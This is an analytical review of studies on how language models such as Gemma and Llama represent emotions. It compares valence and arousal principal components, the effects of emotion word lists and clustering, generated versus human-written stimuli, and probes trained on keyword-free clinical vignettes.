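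But the entries reflect more than lexical co-occurrence, because Gemma learns them together with all its layers, by predicting text. It also uses the same embedding table at the end of the network, where it scores each possible next token by comparing the token's entry with the final activation. Two tokens can therefore receive similar entries because the whole network predicts them in similar situations. If Gemma's layers learn that a betrayal makes both "sobbing" and "shouting" likely, training can pull those entries together. The table may then contain some of what the layers learn about situations.

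Systems that learn only from co-occurrence are a cleaner test. The word2vec component that Hollis and Westbury matched with valence, at .50, shows that such an axis doesn't require a deep network. Gemma's figure of .48 is close, but probably by coincidence, because it comes from stories about 171 emotions, whereas the word2vec figure comes from thousands of separate words of all kinds.

The baseline also can't show that the valence axis at layer 31 comes from the one in the embedding table. Two axes that correlate with the same ratings at .48 and .72 could have a correlation with each other anywhere from −.26 to .95. The agreement of .88 between the pairwise similarities makes a correlation near the top of that range more likely. But two layers can arrange the emotions in the same way along entirely different directions in the model's activations.

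Each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the original entry remains in the sum. But the average activation is about 20 times as long at layer 31 as after the first layer, so the entry's contribution would be very small by then unless later layers had strengthened it. Hollowell proposes measuring the angle between the two valence directions and how much of the variation among emotions at the later layer lies along the earlier direction. Even a close match would not prove that the later direction depends on the earlier one, so Hollowell also proposes changing the activations along the embedding table's direction and checking whether valence changes in later layers.

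Hollowell suggests, without settling the question, that valence may be lexical and arousal situational. This is plausible, since "funeral" is unpleasant in almost any story, while "running" can appear in a chase or a quiet morning scene. The weak arousal correlation in all six embedding tables fits this account. However, the representation of valence also improves substantially in the later layers, so valence can't be entirely lexical in the sense of being complete before the first layer. Valence also accounts for at least twice as much variance as arousal at the layers Hollowell analysed, which makes it easier to recover with a principal component.

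Shuffling the words within each story would help distinguish the two explanations. The embedding-table baseline would hardly change, apart from words that moved across the 50-token cutoff, but Gemma's layers would receive text with no coherent events. If the arousal axis still appeared at layer 31, combinations of words that convey agitation would be enough to produce it. If it disappeared while valence remained, the situational account of arousal would have much better support, although shuffled text is so unlike ordinary writing that it might disrupt the layers in ways unrelated to the loss of events.

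## Twenty-seven emotions or 171: how the word list moves the arousal axis

The weak arousal axis in Gemma's embedding table may reflect how little a single word conveys about arousal. But arousal can also stop correlating with its component when only the list of emotions changes and the model, layer and stories stay the same. This possibility arose because two studies disagreed. In April 2026, Sun and colleagues used 27 emotions in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* and reported a principal component for valence but none for arousal. In September, Hollowell used 171 emotions and found arousal on PC2 of Gemma 2 27B, with a correlation of .67.

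### Twenty-seven labels from Reddit

Sun and colleagues took their emotions from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labeled with 27 emotions and neutral, which Choi and Weber also used. They kept the comments with exactly one emotion label and recorded a model's activation at the last token of each. Each emotion's vector is the average activation over its comments minus the average over the neutral ones. Subtracting the neutral average doesn't change the principal components, because PCA first subtracts the mean of the 27 vectors, which removes anything they share. In this respect the method matches Hollowell's.

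The researchers then asked each model to rate the valence and arousal of the 27 labels. In Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, PC1 correlated with the valence ratings at up to .89, but no single component correlated with arousal above .54. To recover arousal, they needed ridge regression, a supervised method that predicts the ratings from several components at once while keeping the weights small. The correlations rose to .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. In two Qwen3 models, the arousal correlations were .79 and .81. Fitting to human ratings instead of the models' own worked at least as well.

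High correlations are fairly easy to get with only 27 emotions. Even if ten components were pure noise, an ordinary regression on them would explain 10/26 of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about .62. Ridge regression reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sun and colleagues got better evidence for the arousal direction by adding it to Llama's activations while the model wrote. A separate rating model then scored the text up to .50 higher for arousal on a five-point scale, with hardly any change in valence. Subtracting the direction lowered the arousal score by only .16.

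The 27 emotions also form a rough circle when plotted on the two fitted axes. This is weak evidence for a circumplex, because the regression places each emotion close to its rating, so a ring in the ratings will reappear in the plot. The ring is also loose. Sun and colleagues measure how ring-like the plot is by dividing the average distance from the centre by the standard deviation of those distances, which gives infinity for a perfect ring and 2.83 for an evenly filled disc. Llama scores 4.08, Qwen3-8B 3.13 and Qwen3-14B 2.76, so Qwen3-14B's plot is no more ring-like than a disc by this measure.

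*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (Iyer, Koyejo and Shani, 2026) reports that the GoEmotions team settled on the 27 categories over several rounds of annotation, dropping emotions that were rare or hard to tell apart. This is sensible for a labelling task, but it leaves arousal unevenly covered, since the list lacks calm, boredom and sleepiness. With few low-arousal emotions, arousal varies less across the list and accounts for less of the variance. The list also differs from Cowen and Keltner's 27 dimensions, which include calmness and boredom, even though Cowen worked on both.

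### Random lists of 27

To test whether the number of emotions could explain the disagreement, Hollowell drew random subsets of 27 from Gemma's 171 vectors and recalculated the components. Arousal no longer aligned with PC2 in two thirds of the subsets. The median correlation fell from .67 to .43, and the middle half of the results ranged from .19 to .65.

PC2 itself must have changed direction, because the noise that small samples add to correlations would not alone have produced this result. If PC2 had kept its direction and only the number of rated emotions had fallen to 27, the middle half of the correlations would have run from roughly .59 to .74.

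Hollowell also checked two other explanations, the cleaning step and the source of the ratings. PC2 still correlated with arousal at .62 without the cleaning step, and at .64 across 161 emotions with ratings from NRC-VAD, a large lexicon that Sun and colleagues also used. With supervision and several components, arousal reached .89 in Gemma, close to the .87 in Llama, so the two models may well contain similar information about arousal.

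Hollowell concludes that the size of the list accounts for the disagreement. The random subsets make the Llama result unsurprising, but I would not say they explain it, since arousal stayed on PC2 in a third of them.

The .43 also seems to describe PC2 alone, whereas .54 was the best result for any component in Llama. The studies also differed in their texts and in whether they used the last token or an average over many. Hollowell's vectors allow a more direct test, because about two thirds of the GoEmotions labels have an obvious counterpart among the 171 emotions, such as "amused" for amusement. Calculating components from those emotions alone would show whether the arousal axis disappears with this particular list.

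### Lists of 45, 126 and 161

A control that Hollowell published in October 2026 complicates the explanation based on size. The main analysis of six Gemma 2 models calculates the components from all 171 emotions and uses Russell and Mehrabian's ratings, which cover 45 of them, only for comparison. For the control, Hollowell recalculated the components from those 45 emotions alone. Hollowell had predicted that this would move arousal off PC2, and arousal dropped to PC3 in all six models.

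The arousal axis was still present, but as PC3. This component correlated with the arousal ratings at .67 to .77, at least as well as PC2 had in the main analysis (.36 to .67). With Llama, by contrast, no component matched arousal well.

Hollowell repeated the control with other lists and ratings:

| Source of ratings | Emotions in the list | Models with arousal on PC2 | Best component in the other models |
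|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mehrabian | 45 | 0 of 6 | PC3 in all six |
| NRC-VAD | The same 45 | 0 of 6 | PC3 in all six |
| NRC-VAD | 161 | 5 of 6 | PC3 in one |
| Warriner | 126 | 2 of 6 | PC3 in one, PC4 in three |
| Warriner | 42 of the 45 | 2 of 6 | PC3 in four |

With the list of 126 emotions instead of the list of 161, arousal was no longer on PC2 in four of the six models. In the 27B base model, which has the strongest arousal correlation on the full list, it moved to PC4. This difference in list size alone should have little effect, so the choice of words probably matters too. The comparison can't establish this, because the two lists differ in size, membership and the source of the ratings. When the components come from all 171 emotions, Warriner's arousal ratings also match the 27B base model's PC2 less well than NRC-VAD's do (.50 compared with .64).

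Random subsets don't fully separate size from composition either, because a small list is more likely to be lopsided. The 171 emotions include a family of 16 that are mostly calm and pleasant, such as "serene" and "relaxed". A random list of 27 would contain at most one of them nearly a quarter of the time. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from accidental gaps. Researchers could separate the two by varying the share of calm words with the number of emotions fixed, then varying the number with that share fixed.

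The list seems to matter more than which of the six models a researcher studies. Hollowell resampled the 45 emotions 1,000 times, giving all six models the same draw each time. Arousal fell on PC2 in 25 to 36 percent of the draws, depending on the model. If the models' results were independent, with a 30 percent chance each, all six would have arousal on PC2 in fewer than one draw in 1,000. Instead, all six had it there in 22 percent of the draws and none did in another 59 percent, so they agreed completely about four times in five. The six models are closely related and were given the same stories, so unrelated models might agree less often.

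### Why PC2 and PC3 trade places

PC2 and PC3 explain nearly equal shares of the variance, differing by only 1.8 points in the 27B base model. If the 171 emotions were a random sample from a larger vocabulary, the usual approximation would give this gap a standard error of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.7 for a list of 45 and 4.8 for a list of 27. These figures are rough because a list full of synonyms is not a random sample, but even with the full list, it is hard to tell which component explains more of the variance.

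The two components can also rotate without fully changing places. When their variances are nearly equal, many pairs of directions in the plane they share fit the data almost equally well, so changing a few words in the list can rotate both components. Suppose the best direction in that plane correlates with arousal at .75. At 25 degrees from that direction, PC2 correlates with arousal at .68. At 45 degrees, PC2 and PC3 both correlate at .53, and a researcher who examined one component at a time would find no good arousal axis. At 65 degrees, PC2's correlation falls to .32 and PC3's rises to .68.

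Hollowell found that arousal's correlation with PC2 alone varies from .36 to .67 across the six Gemma models, while its correlation with the best combination of PC2 and PC3 stays between .725 and .750. In the base models, including PC3 raises the correlation by .225 at 2B, .149 at 9B and .078 at 27B. Larger models may therefore have a clearer arousal component without having more information about arousal. Reporting the correlation with the PC2–PC3 plane would make studies easier to compare than reporting whether arousal falls on PC2.

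The same problem hardly affects valence. PC1 accounts for about twice as much variance as PC2, so a modest change to the word list is unlikely to reverse their order.

### How synonyms make families

The number of near-synonyms a word list includes for each emotion affects the emotion families. K-means is designed to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and the centres of their groups. Merging a group of a vectors with a group of b vectors, when their centres are a distance d apart, increases that total by ab/(a + b) × d².

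Gemma's fear family has 29 members, including "disgusted". Keeping that word with the other 28 adds 28/29 × d², or .97d², to the squared error that k-means minimises, where d is the distance between "disgusted" and the centre of the other 28. If the list had six words for revulsion, with their centre at the same distance from fear, keeping them in the fear family would add 168/34 × d², or 4.9d². Creating a separate disgust family would then reduce the error about five times as much, although disgust would be no more distinct from fear than before. Likewise, a list with many words for fear produces a dense fear cluster, to which k-means can easily assign its own centre.

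The number of synonyms also affects how cohesive a family appears. Hollowell measured what share of each emotion's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own family. The average is .95 for the 17 anger words and about .89 for the fear family, but only .28 for the family of "droopy", "sleepy", "sluggish" and "tired". Each word in a four-member family can have at most three neighbours from that family, so the highest possible score is .30. Relative to that limit, the sleepy words are about as cohesive as the angry ones. The astonishment family has 12 members and could have scored 1, so its score of .45 does reflect low cohesion.

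The adjusted Rand index between Hollowell's ten-family groupings averages .69, but the least similar pair scored only .47, about the same as the agreement between layer 31 and the embedding table. "Infatuated", "paranoid", "embarrassed" and "bored" were among the words that changed families most often. "Infatuated" has one fairly close neighbour, "aroused" (cosine .55), and no other above .28.

This instability is evidence against ten natural families, though joy, anger and fear did recur. Those three may have recurred partly because the list has many words for them (24, 17 and 29). But having many words isn't enough to make a family stable. The largest family has 32 words, ranging from "sad" and "miserable" to "lazy" and "nostalgic", and is less stable. A fairer test of basic-emotion structure would use the same number of words for each proposed family, including sadness and disgust.

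Gemma's groupings agree with Claude Sonnet 4.5's at .66 on average, nearly as well as they agree with one another. Different models may learn the same loose families, but the agreement could also come from shared materials, because both studies used the same 171 words and had Claude write the stories.

### More unpleasant words than pleasant ones

In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fall on the unpleasant side of PC1. Zero on this axis is the average position of the listed emotions rather than a neutral feeling. Because the positions add up to zero, the 78 pleasant emotions must on average lie 93/78, or 1.19, times as far from zero as the unpleasant ones. A plot with fewer but more extreme pleasant emotions therefore needn't reflect anything unusual about the model.

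Hollowell tested whether the surplus of unpleasant emotions came from Gemma or from the list. He used NRC-VAD valence ratings for 161 of the emotions to predict their positions on PC1. If Gemma represented emotions as more unpleasant than people rate them, the actual positions should tend towards the unpleasant side of the predictions. Instead, the median difference was .05 standard deviations towards the pleasant side, and a two-sided test for a shift gave p = .99. The predictions put 101 emotions on the unpleasant side of PC1, but only 88 were there.

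The surplus therefore seems to come from the word list. The test could not have detected a uniform shift towards unpleasantness, because this kind of regression sets the average difference to zero, but subtracting the average emotion would already have removed such a shift. The imbalance is moderate, at about 63 percent by the predicted count, well below the 86 percent at which arousal would become PC1 in the earlier invented example.

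### Reddit labels as the yardstick

The choice of categories also matters when researchers use them to judge how finely a model distinguishes emotions. Iyer and colleagues asked seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to identify the emotion in each of 36,308 GoEmotions comments, then applied k-means to the activations at the final position of the prompt. They clustered individual texts, whereas Hollowell used one average vector per emotion.

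In all seven models, the clearest division was into two groups. After matching the groups to positive and negative comments, the researchers classified those comments with a balanced accuracy of 78 to 84 percent. Agreement with the 28 categories (27 emotions and neutral) was much weaker, peaking at .17 to .21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Iyer and colleagues call this pattern "overcompression".

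The models retained the finer distinctions. Linear probes recovered the 28 categories with an average score of .36 to .40, where 1 is perfect and every category counts equally. The categories' average vectors also spread over roughly 8 to 12 effective dimensions. Valence is evidently the most prominent of many differences among the activations.

Whether this counts as overcompression depends on the reference categories. The 28-category scheme needed 13 to 17 clusters to reach 95 percent of its best agreement. When Iyer and colleagues combined the same labels into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral, two to four clusters were enough. With only those four categories, a researcher would have had little reason to call the models' geometry compressed.

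GoEmotions reports that human judgements of the comments also cluster into broader sentiment groups. The annotators agreed relatively poorly on nervousness, which the models often grouped with fear. Iyer and colleagues therefore say that the mismatch is with the dataset's categories, not with human psychology.

The categories also differ greatly in size, with 12,823 neutral comments but only 39 for grief and 51 for pride. Merging the grief comments with a much larger group adds less than 39d² to the k-means total, whereas merging two groups of 1,000 comments at the same distance adds 500d². K-means is therefore unlikely to separate grief, even if it is quite distinct. An emotion's frequency on Reddit affects the clusters in the same way as its number of synonyms does in a word list. Iyer and colleagues did not repeat the full comparison with balanced categories, so the size of this effect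 is unknown.

The result also depended on the prompt. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the best agreement with the 28 categories was .171 at the final position of the prompt, but .106 when the input was the comment without a question about emotion. Averaging over the comment's tokens within the prompt gave .045. At the final position, the model is about to output the name of an emotion, so the activations there may reflect the label it will produce as well as its processing of the comment.

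Disgust shows how much an emotion's neighbours can depend on these choices. In the Reddit comments it tended to cluster with anger, although the dataset puts them in different families. In Hollowell's analysis of the 171 emotions, "disgusted" was in the fear family. The studies also used different models, methods and texts, so the word list alone may not explain the change, but neither result is a safe guide to where disgust belongs in general.

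## Single words, generated stories and human-written text compared

After choosing a list of emotions, a researcher has to choose what the model will read. The input may be the word "afraid" alone, a sentence that names the emotion ("Maria was afraid"), a generated story that conveys fear without naming it, or a post in which someone describes a frightening day. Each can produce a vector labelled "afraid", but the vectors may differ.

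A single word gives the model only that word's usual associations. A sentence adds a situation, but the emotion word is still present and may dominate the result. A generated story leaves out the emotion word but usually conveys a single emotion, often through stock signs such as trembling hands. Human-written posts are more varied, but researchers don't control their topics, and people often express several emotions at once.

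### The same word with and without a sentence

Öhman and Mohammad (2026), in *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity*, measured how much a sentence changes the way people judge a word. University students judged 50 English words as positive, negative, both or neither, first in isolation and later in two different sentences each. In 56.8 percent of 1,617 comparisons from 29 students, a student judged a word differently once it was in a sentence. Four of the words were controls, with sentences written to preserve their usual meaning. Judgements of those changed 19.9 percent of the time, which roughly indicates how often people simply change their minds.

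The sentences mostly made the words less ambiguous. Students judged words to be both positive and negative 23.2 percent of the time in isolation and 8.9 percent of the time in a sentence. Words judged to be both in isolation became positive in 39.2 percent of cases and negative in 34.9 percent. The average intensity of the associated emotions did not change.

Öhman and Mohammad chose words that were likely to depend on context and wrote most of the sentences to change how those words were read, so the 56.8 percent figure can't be generalized to English as a whole. Names of emotions, such as "terrified", presumably vary less with context. The result still matters for human norms, because people rate words in isolation and researchers then compare those ratings with vectors derived from whole stories.

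Surprise is probably the emotion most affected. Öhman and Mohammad also compared the emotions conveyed by news headlines with separate ratings of the headlines' valence. The 49 headlines that conveyed surprise had an average valence of 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, almost exactly the midpoint. Even with the same model and the same word, a "surprised" vector would probably fall on the pleasant side of PC1 if it were derived from stories about unexpected gifts, and on the unpleasant side if the stories were about unexpected bills.

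Mixed emotions are a further problem with posts. When GoEmotions annotators labelled a Reddit comment with more than one emotion, they combined a positive emotion with a negative one 16.3 percent of the time. In a collection of tweets, those labelled with anger were 0.20 more pleasant, on a scale from 0 to 1, if they were also labelled with joy. An anger vector averaged over such tweets would contain some joy, and the amount would depend on the collection.

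### The same emotions in two sets of stories

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each read their own stories about the 171 emotions and the other's. Valence appeared in all four combinations, with PC1 correlations that peaked between .72 and .83. The correlation between PC2 and arousal peaked at .17 and .21 on the Apertus stories, and at .45 and .41 on the Gemma stories. (The layer-by-layer results include slightly higher peaks for two of the combinations, .21 instead of .17 and .43 instead of .41.)

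Both models detected more arousal in the Gemma stories, so the difference doesn't come from each model processing its own text best. The paper suggests that the Gemma stories vary more in narrative intensity and include more physical signs of arousal, but leaves testing this to later work.

Alternatively, the Apertus stories may convey arousal about equally well but differ in some other way that dominates PC2. The paper reports arousal only for PC2, and arousal can easily move to PC3 when the two components have similar variances. Its valence results show that looking at a single component can be misleading. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation between PC1 and valence fell from .83 at layer 16 to .14 at layer 17 on the Gemma stories, and from .75 to .13 on the Apertus stories. Yet the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed fairly similar, with any two layers scoring at least .73 on a measure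 where 1 means identical. The information about valence had probably moved to another component.

On the Apertus stories, however, the arousal correlation was low at all 71 layers examined in the two models. A chance swap of components at a few layers can't explain that, so any competing difference must have been present at all of them. Story length is one candidate, since the Apertus stories ranged from 65 to 665 words and the Gemma stories from 81 to 298, and the researchers averaged over all of a story's tokens.

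Topic may also explain some of the gap between .21 and .45. Each set had 100 topics but only nine stories per emotion, so an emotion could cover at most nine topics, and different emotions must have had different ones. The average effect of topic therefore doesn't cancel out, whereas it does in the stories of Sofroniew and colleagues. A few unusual stories can also noticeably shift an average of nine. A second set of stories from each writer would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

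### Reading a text and writing one

In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) gave the same short passages about 21 emotions to twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models were a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families. Each emotion's vector was the model's average last-token activation on passages about that emotion, minus the average over all 21 emotions.

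Across instruction-tuned models from five families, the tables of similarities between emotions agreed at .74 to .92 (average .83). The families come from four developers (two are versions of Llama), so the agreement isn't limited to one developer's models. But all the models processed the same passages, and similarities in the passages' wording could have made the tables agree.

The sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, did not fit the pattern, as its base version agreed with every other model at only about .2. That version's activations for unrelated neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of .997. Jeong therefore treats the low agreement as unreliable rather than as evidence of a different emotion geometry.

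All of these vectors came from models reading finished text. Researchers can also ask a model to write about an emotion and record its activations as it writes. In the method Jeong examined, the model writes stories from five templates, and the researcher takes the activation halfway through each story. The emotion's vector is the average of these activations minus the average for neutral stories. The request presumably names the emotion, so the name can affect the activation even if it never appears in the story. Each model also writes its own stories, so different models are no longer compared on the same stimuli.

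Jeong divides the apparent difference between reading and generating into four parts:

1. **Reading versus generating.** The similarity tables from the two methods agreed at only .09 for Mistral 7B and .36 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the size of the difference depends on the model.
2. **Settings within the generation method.** Changes to eight settings, including the number of prompts, the layer and the point in the story where the researcher takes the activation, reduced agreement to .02 or .03 in both models.
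3. **Numerical precision.** When the eight settings were the same but one run stored numbers in 16 bits and the other in 8, agreement was .22 for Mistral and .53 for Llama.
4. **Bias from comparing separate experiments.** Two published sets of vectors can differ in method, settings and precision at once. Jeong found that a direct comparison made the results look too similar for Mistral and too different for Llama.

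The second part is the most worrying for comparing published studies, because two studies could both use "generation" and still have almost unrelated similarity tables. But a single figure for eight settings doesn't show which setting matters most.

Numerical precision may affect the results partly through the stimuli. When a model reads a fixed text, rounding changes the activations only slightly. Hollowell compared 16-bit with 32-bit calculations on the same stories, and the two sets of emotion vectors had an average cosine similarity above .9999. Rounding to 8 bits is coarser, but when the model generates the stories itself, rounding can also change which token it chooses. Every later token can then change too, so the two runs' vectors come from different stories.

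The generation method also used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token. Ten stories from the same template would normally be identical, so the 50 samples per emotion might contain only five different stories. With so few stories, low agreement could come from either noisy averages or a real difference between reading and writing.

### From generated sentences to human-written text

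Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, tested whether emotion directions found in synthetic text also appear in human-written text. They started with neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. This keeps a sentence's topic from revealing its emotion, but the versions then differ mainly in emotional wording, so the vocabulary hypothesis is hard to rule out from these sentences alone.

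They then used eight human-written datasets in five languages, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi short stories and eighteenth- and nineteenth-century German plays. For each emotion, they compared the average activation on the synthetic sentences with the average on each dataset. The mean cosine was between .83 and .94, depending on the model, and was about as high for the other languages as for English. The directions therefore don't depend on particular English words, although a multilingual model may represent "angry" and its German translation in much the same way.

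These cosines may also overstate the match. If the averages include a component common to all text, even different emotions will look alike. Suppose every average has a shared component of length 3 and an emotion-specific component of length 1, all at right angles to each other. The averages for two different emotions then have a cosine of .90. The cosine between mismatched emotions, such as synthetic anger and human-written joy, would be a useful comparison.

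The match was weaker on other measures. Probes on the human-written text identified the emotion with above-chance average accuracy of 39 to 47 percent. Distances between activations also changed considerably from synthetic to human-written text. The average error score ranged from .15 to .61, or a typical error of very roughly 39 to 78 percent of the typical distance. Reichman and colleagues therefore claim that the emotion directions are shared, not that the distances are the same. In the synthetic sentences, they tentatively identified PC1 as valence, PC2 as dominance and PC4 as arousal, so arousal was not a leading axis here either.

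Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found that emotion vectors from different datasets were nearly interchangeable. The datasets included tweets, dialogues, people's descriptions of events, and generated scenarios from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which deliberately contained no keywords revealing the emotion. To test a vector for anger, they took pairs of texts, one angry and one expressing another emotion, and checked whether the angry text scored higher along the vector. Replacing a vector with one from another dataset reduced accuracy only slightly.

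This test can be fairly easy, because guessing is right half the time and valence alone does better. Suppose an anger vector measures only unpleasantness, and the angry text is compared with one that is equally likely to express happiness, surprise, sadness, fear or disgust. The angry text will reliably score higher than a happy or surprised text, and will score higher than the other three kinds half the time. The expected accuracy is (2 + 3 × .5)/5, or 70 percent, although the vector doesn't distinguish anger from sadness. Maheswaran and Desarkar also found high cosines between vectors from different datasets, which is better evidence that the datasets share more than valence.

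Their prompts may also have made the vectors from different datasets more similar. In a separate experiment, they trained probes to classify six emotions from Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token. Without an instruction, the best accuracy was 97 percent on the generated scenarios but only 57 percent on tweets. When the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion, the accuracy rose to 81 percent on tweets and stayed at 97 percent on the scenarios. After such a question, the activation at the last token partly reflects the coming answer, as in the study by Iyer and colleagues. Vectors taken there could therefore be similar across datasets because the model is doing the same task each time.

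Generated text isn't always easier than human-written text, since probes reached 100 percent on the dialogues. The tweets may also have less reliable labels. The gap between 57 and 97 percent still suggests that a probe's success on generated scenarios poorly predicts its success on ordinary posts.

### Stories and faces

Photographs of faces provide a stronger test of the vocabulary hypothesis, because they contain no emotion words. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that accept both text and images. They derived vectors for six emotions from seven sources: three sets of generated stories, two sets of real faces, generated portraits and generated scenes.

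The image-derived vectors had much the same low-dimensional structure as the story-derived ones. PC1 matched human valence ratings fairly consistently, while the match between PC2 and arousal varied among text sources and among image sources. But correlations across only six emotions are very imprecise, and one must exceed .81 in absolute value to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

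Changing the source altered the geometry more than changing the model did. When different models processed the same source, their similarity tables had a median agreement of .95, compared with .66 when the same model processed different sources. However, the seven sources form 21 pairs, 12 of which pair a text source with an image source, so much of the drop may come from switching between stories and pictures. One set of real faces also produced an unusual geometry, with disgust closer to happiness and fear closer to anger.

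Story-derived and image-derived vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only .15 to .31, even within one model. Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation to align the two sets on five emotions and tested it on the sixth. With the unusual set of faces left out, the cosines for the sixth emotion were .29 to .53.

The sixth emotion isn't a fully independent test. Each vector starts as a difference from the average of all six, so the six add up to zero before rescaling, and any five largely determine the sixth. The comparison with shuffled emotion labels is therefore important. All 27 comparisons exceeded the threshold set by shuffling, but only four of nine did for the unusual set of faces.

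Adding a story-derived vector to the models' activations while they processed a face also made the matching emotion a more likely answer and the other emotions less likely. Image-derived vectors had similar effects. These effects may partly come from making the emotion's name a more likely output. But in one model, adding image-derived vectors for anger or fear also moved its judgement of a scene from "safe" towards "dangerous", and in a broader test, the predicted emotion changed for 47 percent of faces but the predicted gender for only 2 percent.

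These results are good evidence that the vectors don't depend on emotional words in the input, but weaker evidence against the word-statistics hypothesis. This is because vision-language models learn to connect pictures with text, so a frightened face can activate associations that the model originally learned from words.

### Why vectors can transfer when an axis does not

The studies seem to disagree partly because they use different measures. An invented example shows how far those measures can diverge. Suppose stories about joy, calm, fear and sadness differ in three unrelated ways. Valence is +1 for joy and calm and −1 for fear and sadness. Arousal is +0.7 for joy and fear and −0.7 for calm and sadness. The amount of dialogue is +0.5 for joy and sadness and −0.5 for calm and fear. A second writer's stories have the same valence and dialogue but half the arousal (±0.35).

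| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Cosine between the two vectors for the same emotion | .97 |
| Accuracy when vectors from one set classify pairs from the other | 100 percent |
| Agreement between the two similarity tables | .90 |
| Correlation between PC2 and arousal, first set | 1 |
| Correlation between PC2 and arousal, second set | 0 |

In the second set, dialogue varies more than arousal, so it becomes PC2. The vectors from the two sets are still almost interchangeable, because most of what distinguishes the emotions is the same in both. A study that tests transfer would therefore find that the vectors transfer, but one that looks for arousal on PC2 would not find it there.

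This could explain why Maheswaran and Desarkar found interchangeable vectors while *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* found an unstable arousal axis, although the studies also used different models, emotions and prompts. It can't explain agreement as low as the .02 that Jeong found. The similarity tables there were nearly unrelated, so either the vectors had changed or they were too noisy to compare.

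### Do the vectors keep their geometry in ordinary documents?

Hollowell tested whether the geometry derived from Claude's stories also appears when Gemma 2 27B processes ordinary text. An emotion vector's activation on a token measures how far Gemma's internal state points in that vector's direction. For each of the 14,535 pairs of emotions, Hollowell correlated the two vectors' activations across tokens to measure how closely they rise and fall together. These correlations matched the cosines between the vectors (r = .907).

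The match remained close in two checks. Subtracting each document's average to remove differences in topic between documents lowered it only to .895. Removing every token on which any emotion vector's value was in that vector's top 1 percent lowered it to .894.

But Hollowell had saved the token-by-token scores only for the documents that activated each vector most strongly, so the analysis covers 723 of the 47,274 documents and about 3 percent of the tokens. Related vectors often had the same top documents, so this selection may have made them appear to rise and fall together more than they would in a random sample. It could also have changed the match in the other direction. Settling this would require scores for the full collection.

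A more basic problem is that some agreement is likely on almost any text. Two vectors that point in similar directions will produce similar scores for the same activation. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two vectors' scores would exactly equal their cosine, even on text with no emotional content. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the correlation can differ from the cosine. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (.6, .8) have a cosine of .6. Their scores also correlate at .6 if activations vary equally along both coordinates, but at .83 if the standard deviation along the first is twice as large.

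The .907 therefore shows that the uneven variation in these documents did not greatly distort the relations among the vectors, but not that human-written text would have produced the same vectors. Hollowell could estimate how much of the match is automatic by repeating the calculation on emotionally neutral documents. If the result were still about .9, the match would be weak evidence about emotion.

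A more direct test would be to derive new vectors from human-written vignettes or another model's stories and compare their similarity table with the one from Claude's stories. Hollowell proposes this experiment and regards its outcome as open.

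## Clinical vignettes with the emotion words removed

Keeman, a clinical psychologist, has already written vignettes of the kind Hollowell proposes, under stricter rules than Claude had for its stories. The study that used them, published in March 2026, was designed to test whether earlier studies had detected emotions inside language models or only the words for them.

### Ninety-six scenes without emotion words

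The set has twelve vignettes for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. Each emotion has three topics, with four vignettes per topic. Keeman allowed no emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of anyone's inner state, so events and behaviour had to convey the emotion. In one rage vignette, papers lie scattered across a conference table after the discovery of a falsified report. Another 96 texts cover the same topics without anything emotional happening.

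For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts, ten per emotion, from a crowdsourced collection in which people describe their own experiences and use words like "furious". These texts differ from the vignettes in more than vocabulary. Texts in the collection average about 20 words, while the vignettes average about 116 and are third-person scenes by a single author. The labels also don't match exactly. For example, Keeman treats trust as a milder form of admiration, although people can trust a bank without admiring it.

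Keeman ran both sets through six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt gave two worked examples of emotion classification before the text. Keeman recorded the activation at the colon after "Answer", just before the model would name an emotion, and trained probes on every layer.

### Detecting an emotion and identifying it

The probes separated the vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of .999 or 1.000 in every model. The AUROC reached its ceiling between layers 3 and 6. Probes trained to identify which of the eight emotions a text conveyed performed worse without keywords. The table gives their best AUROC, including for probes trained on one kind of text and tested on the other.

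| Model | Keyword-rich only | Keyword-free only | Trained on rich, tested on free | Trained on free, tested on rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | .954 | .852 | .961 |
| Llama 1B tuned | .999 | .933 | .809 | .924 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | .988 | .927 | .947 |
| Llama 8B tuned | 1.000 | .981 | .925 | .950 |
| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | .989 | .943 | .958 |
| Gemma 9B tuned | 1.000 | .987 | .921 | .956 |

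Keeman gives the chance level as 12.5 percent, but that figure is for accuracy. Chance for AUROC is .5, which all these scores still exceed by a wide margin. A score of .933 means that, on average, about 6 of the 84 vignettes on other emotions outrank a vignette on the right one, while a score of .989 means that fewer than one does.

Keeman infers that one mechanism detects emotional significance without keywords and a separate one identifies the emotion, partly relying on keywords. I don't think the scores require this explanation. Choosing among eight emotions is harder than deciding whether a text is emotional, and the probes had only 12 vignettes per emotion, compared with 96 emotional and 96 neutral texts for the simpler task. The lower scores on keyword-free text are also hard to attribute to the missing keywords, because length, style and authorship changed too. Deleting the emotion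 words from the 80 comparison texts would have isolated the effect of those words.

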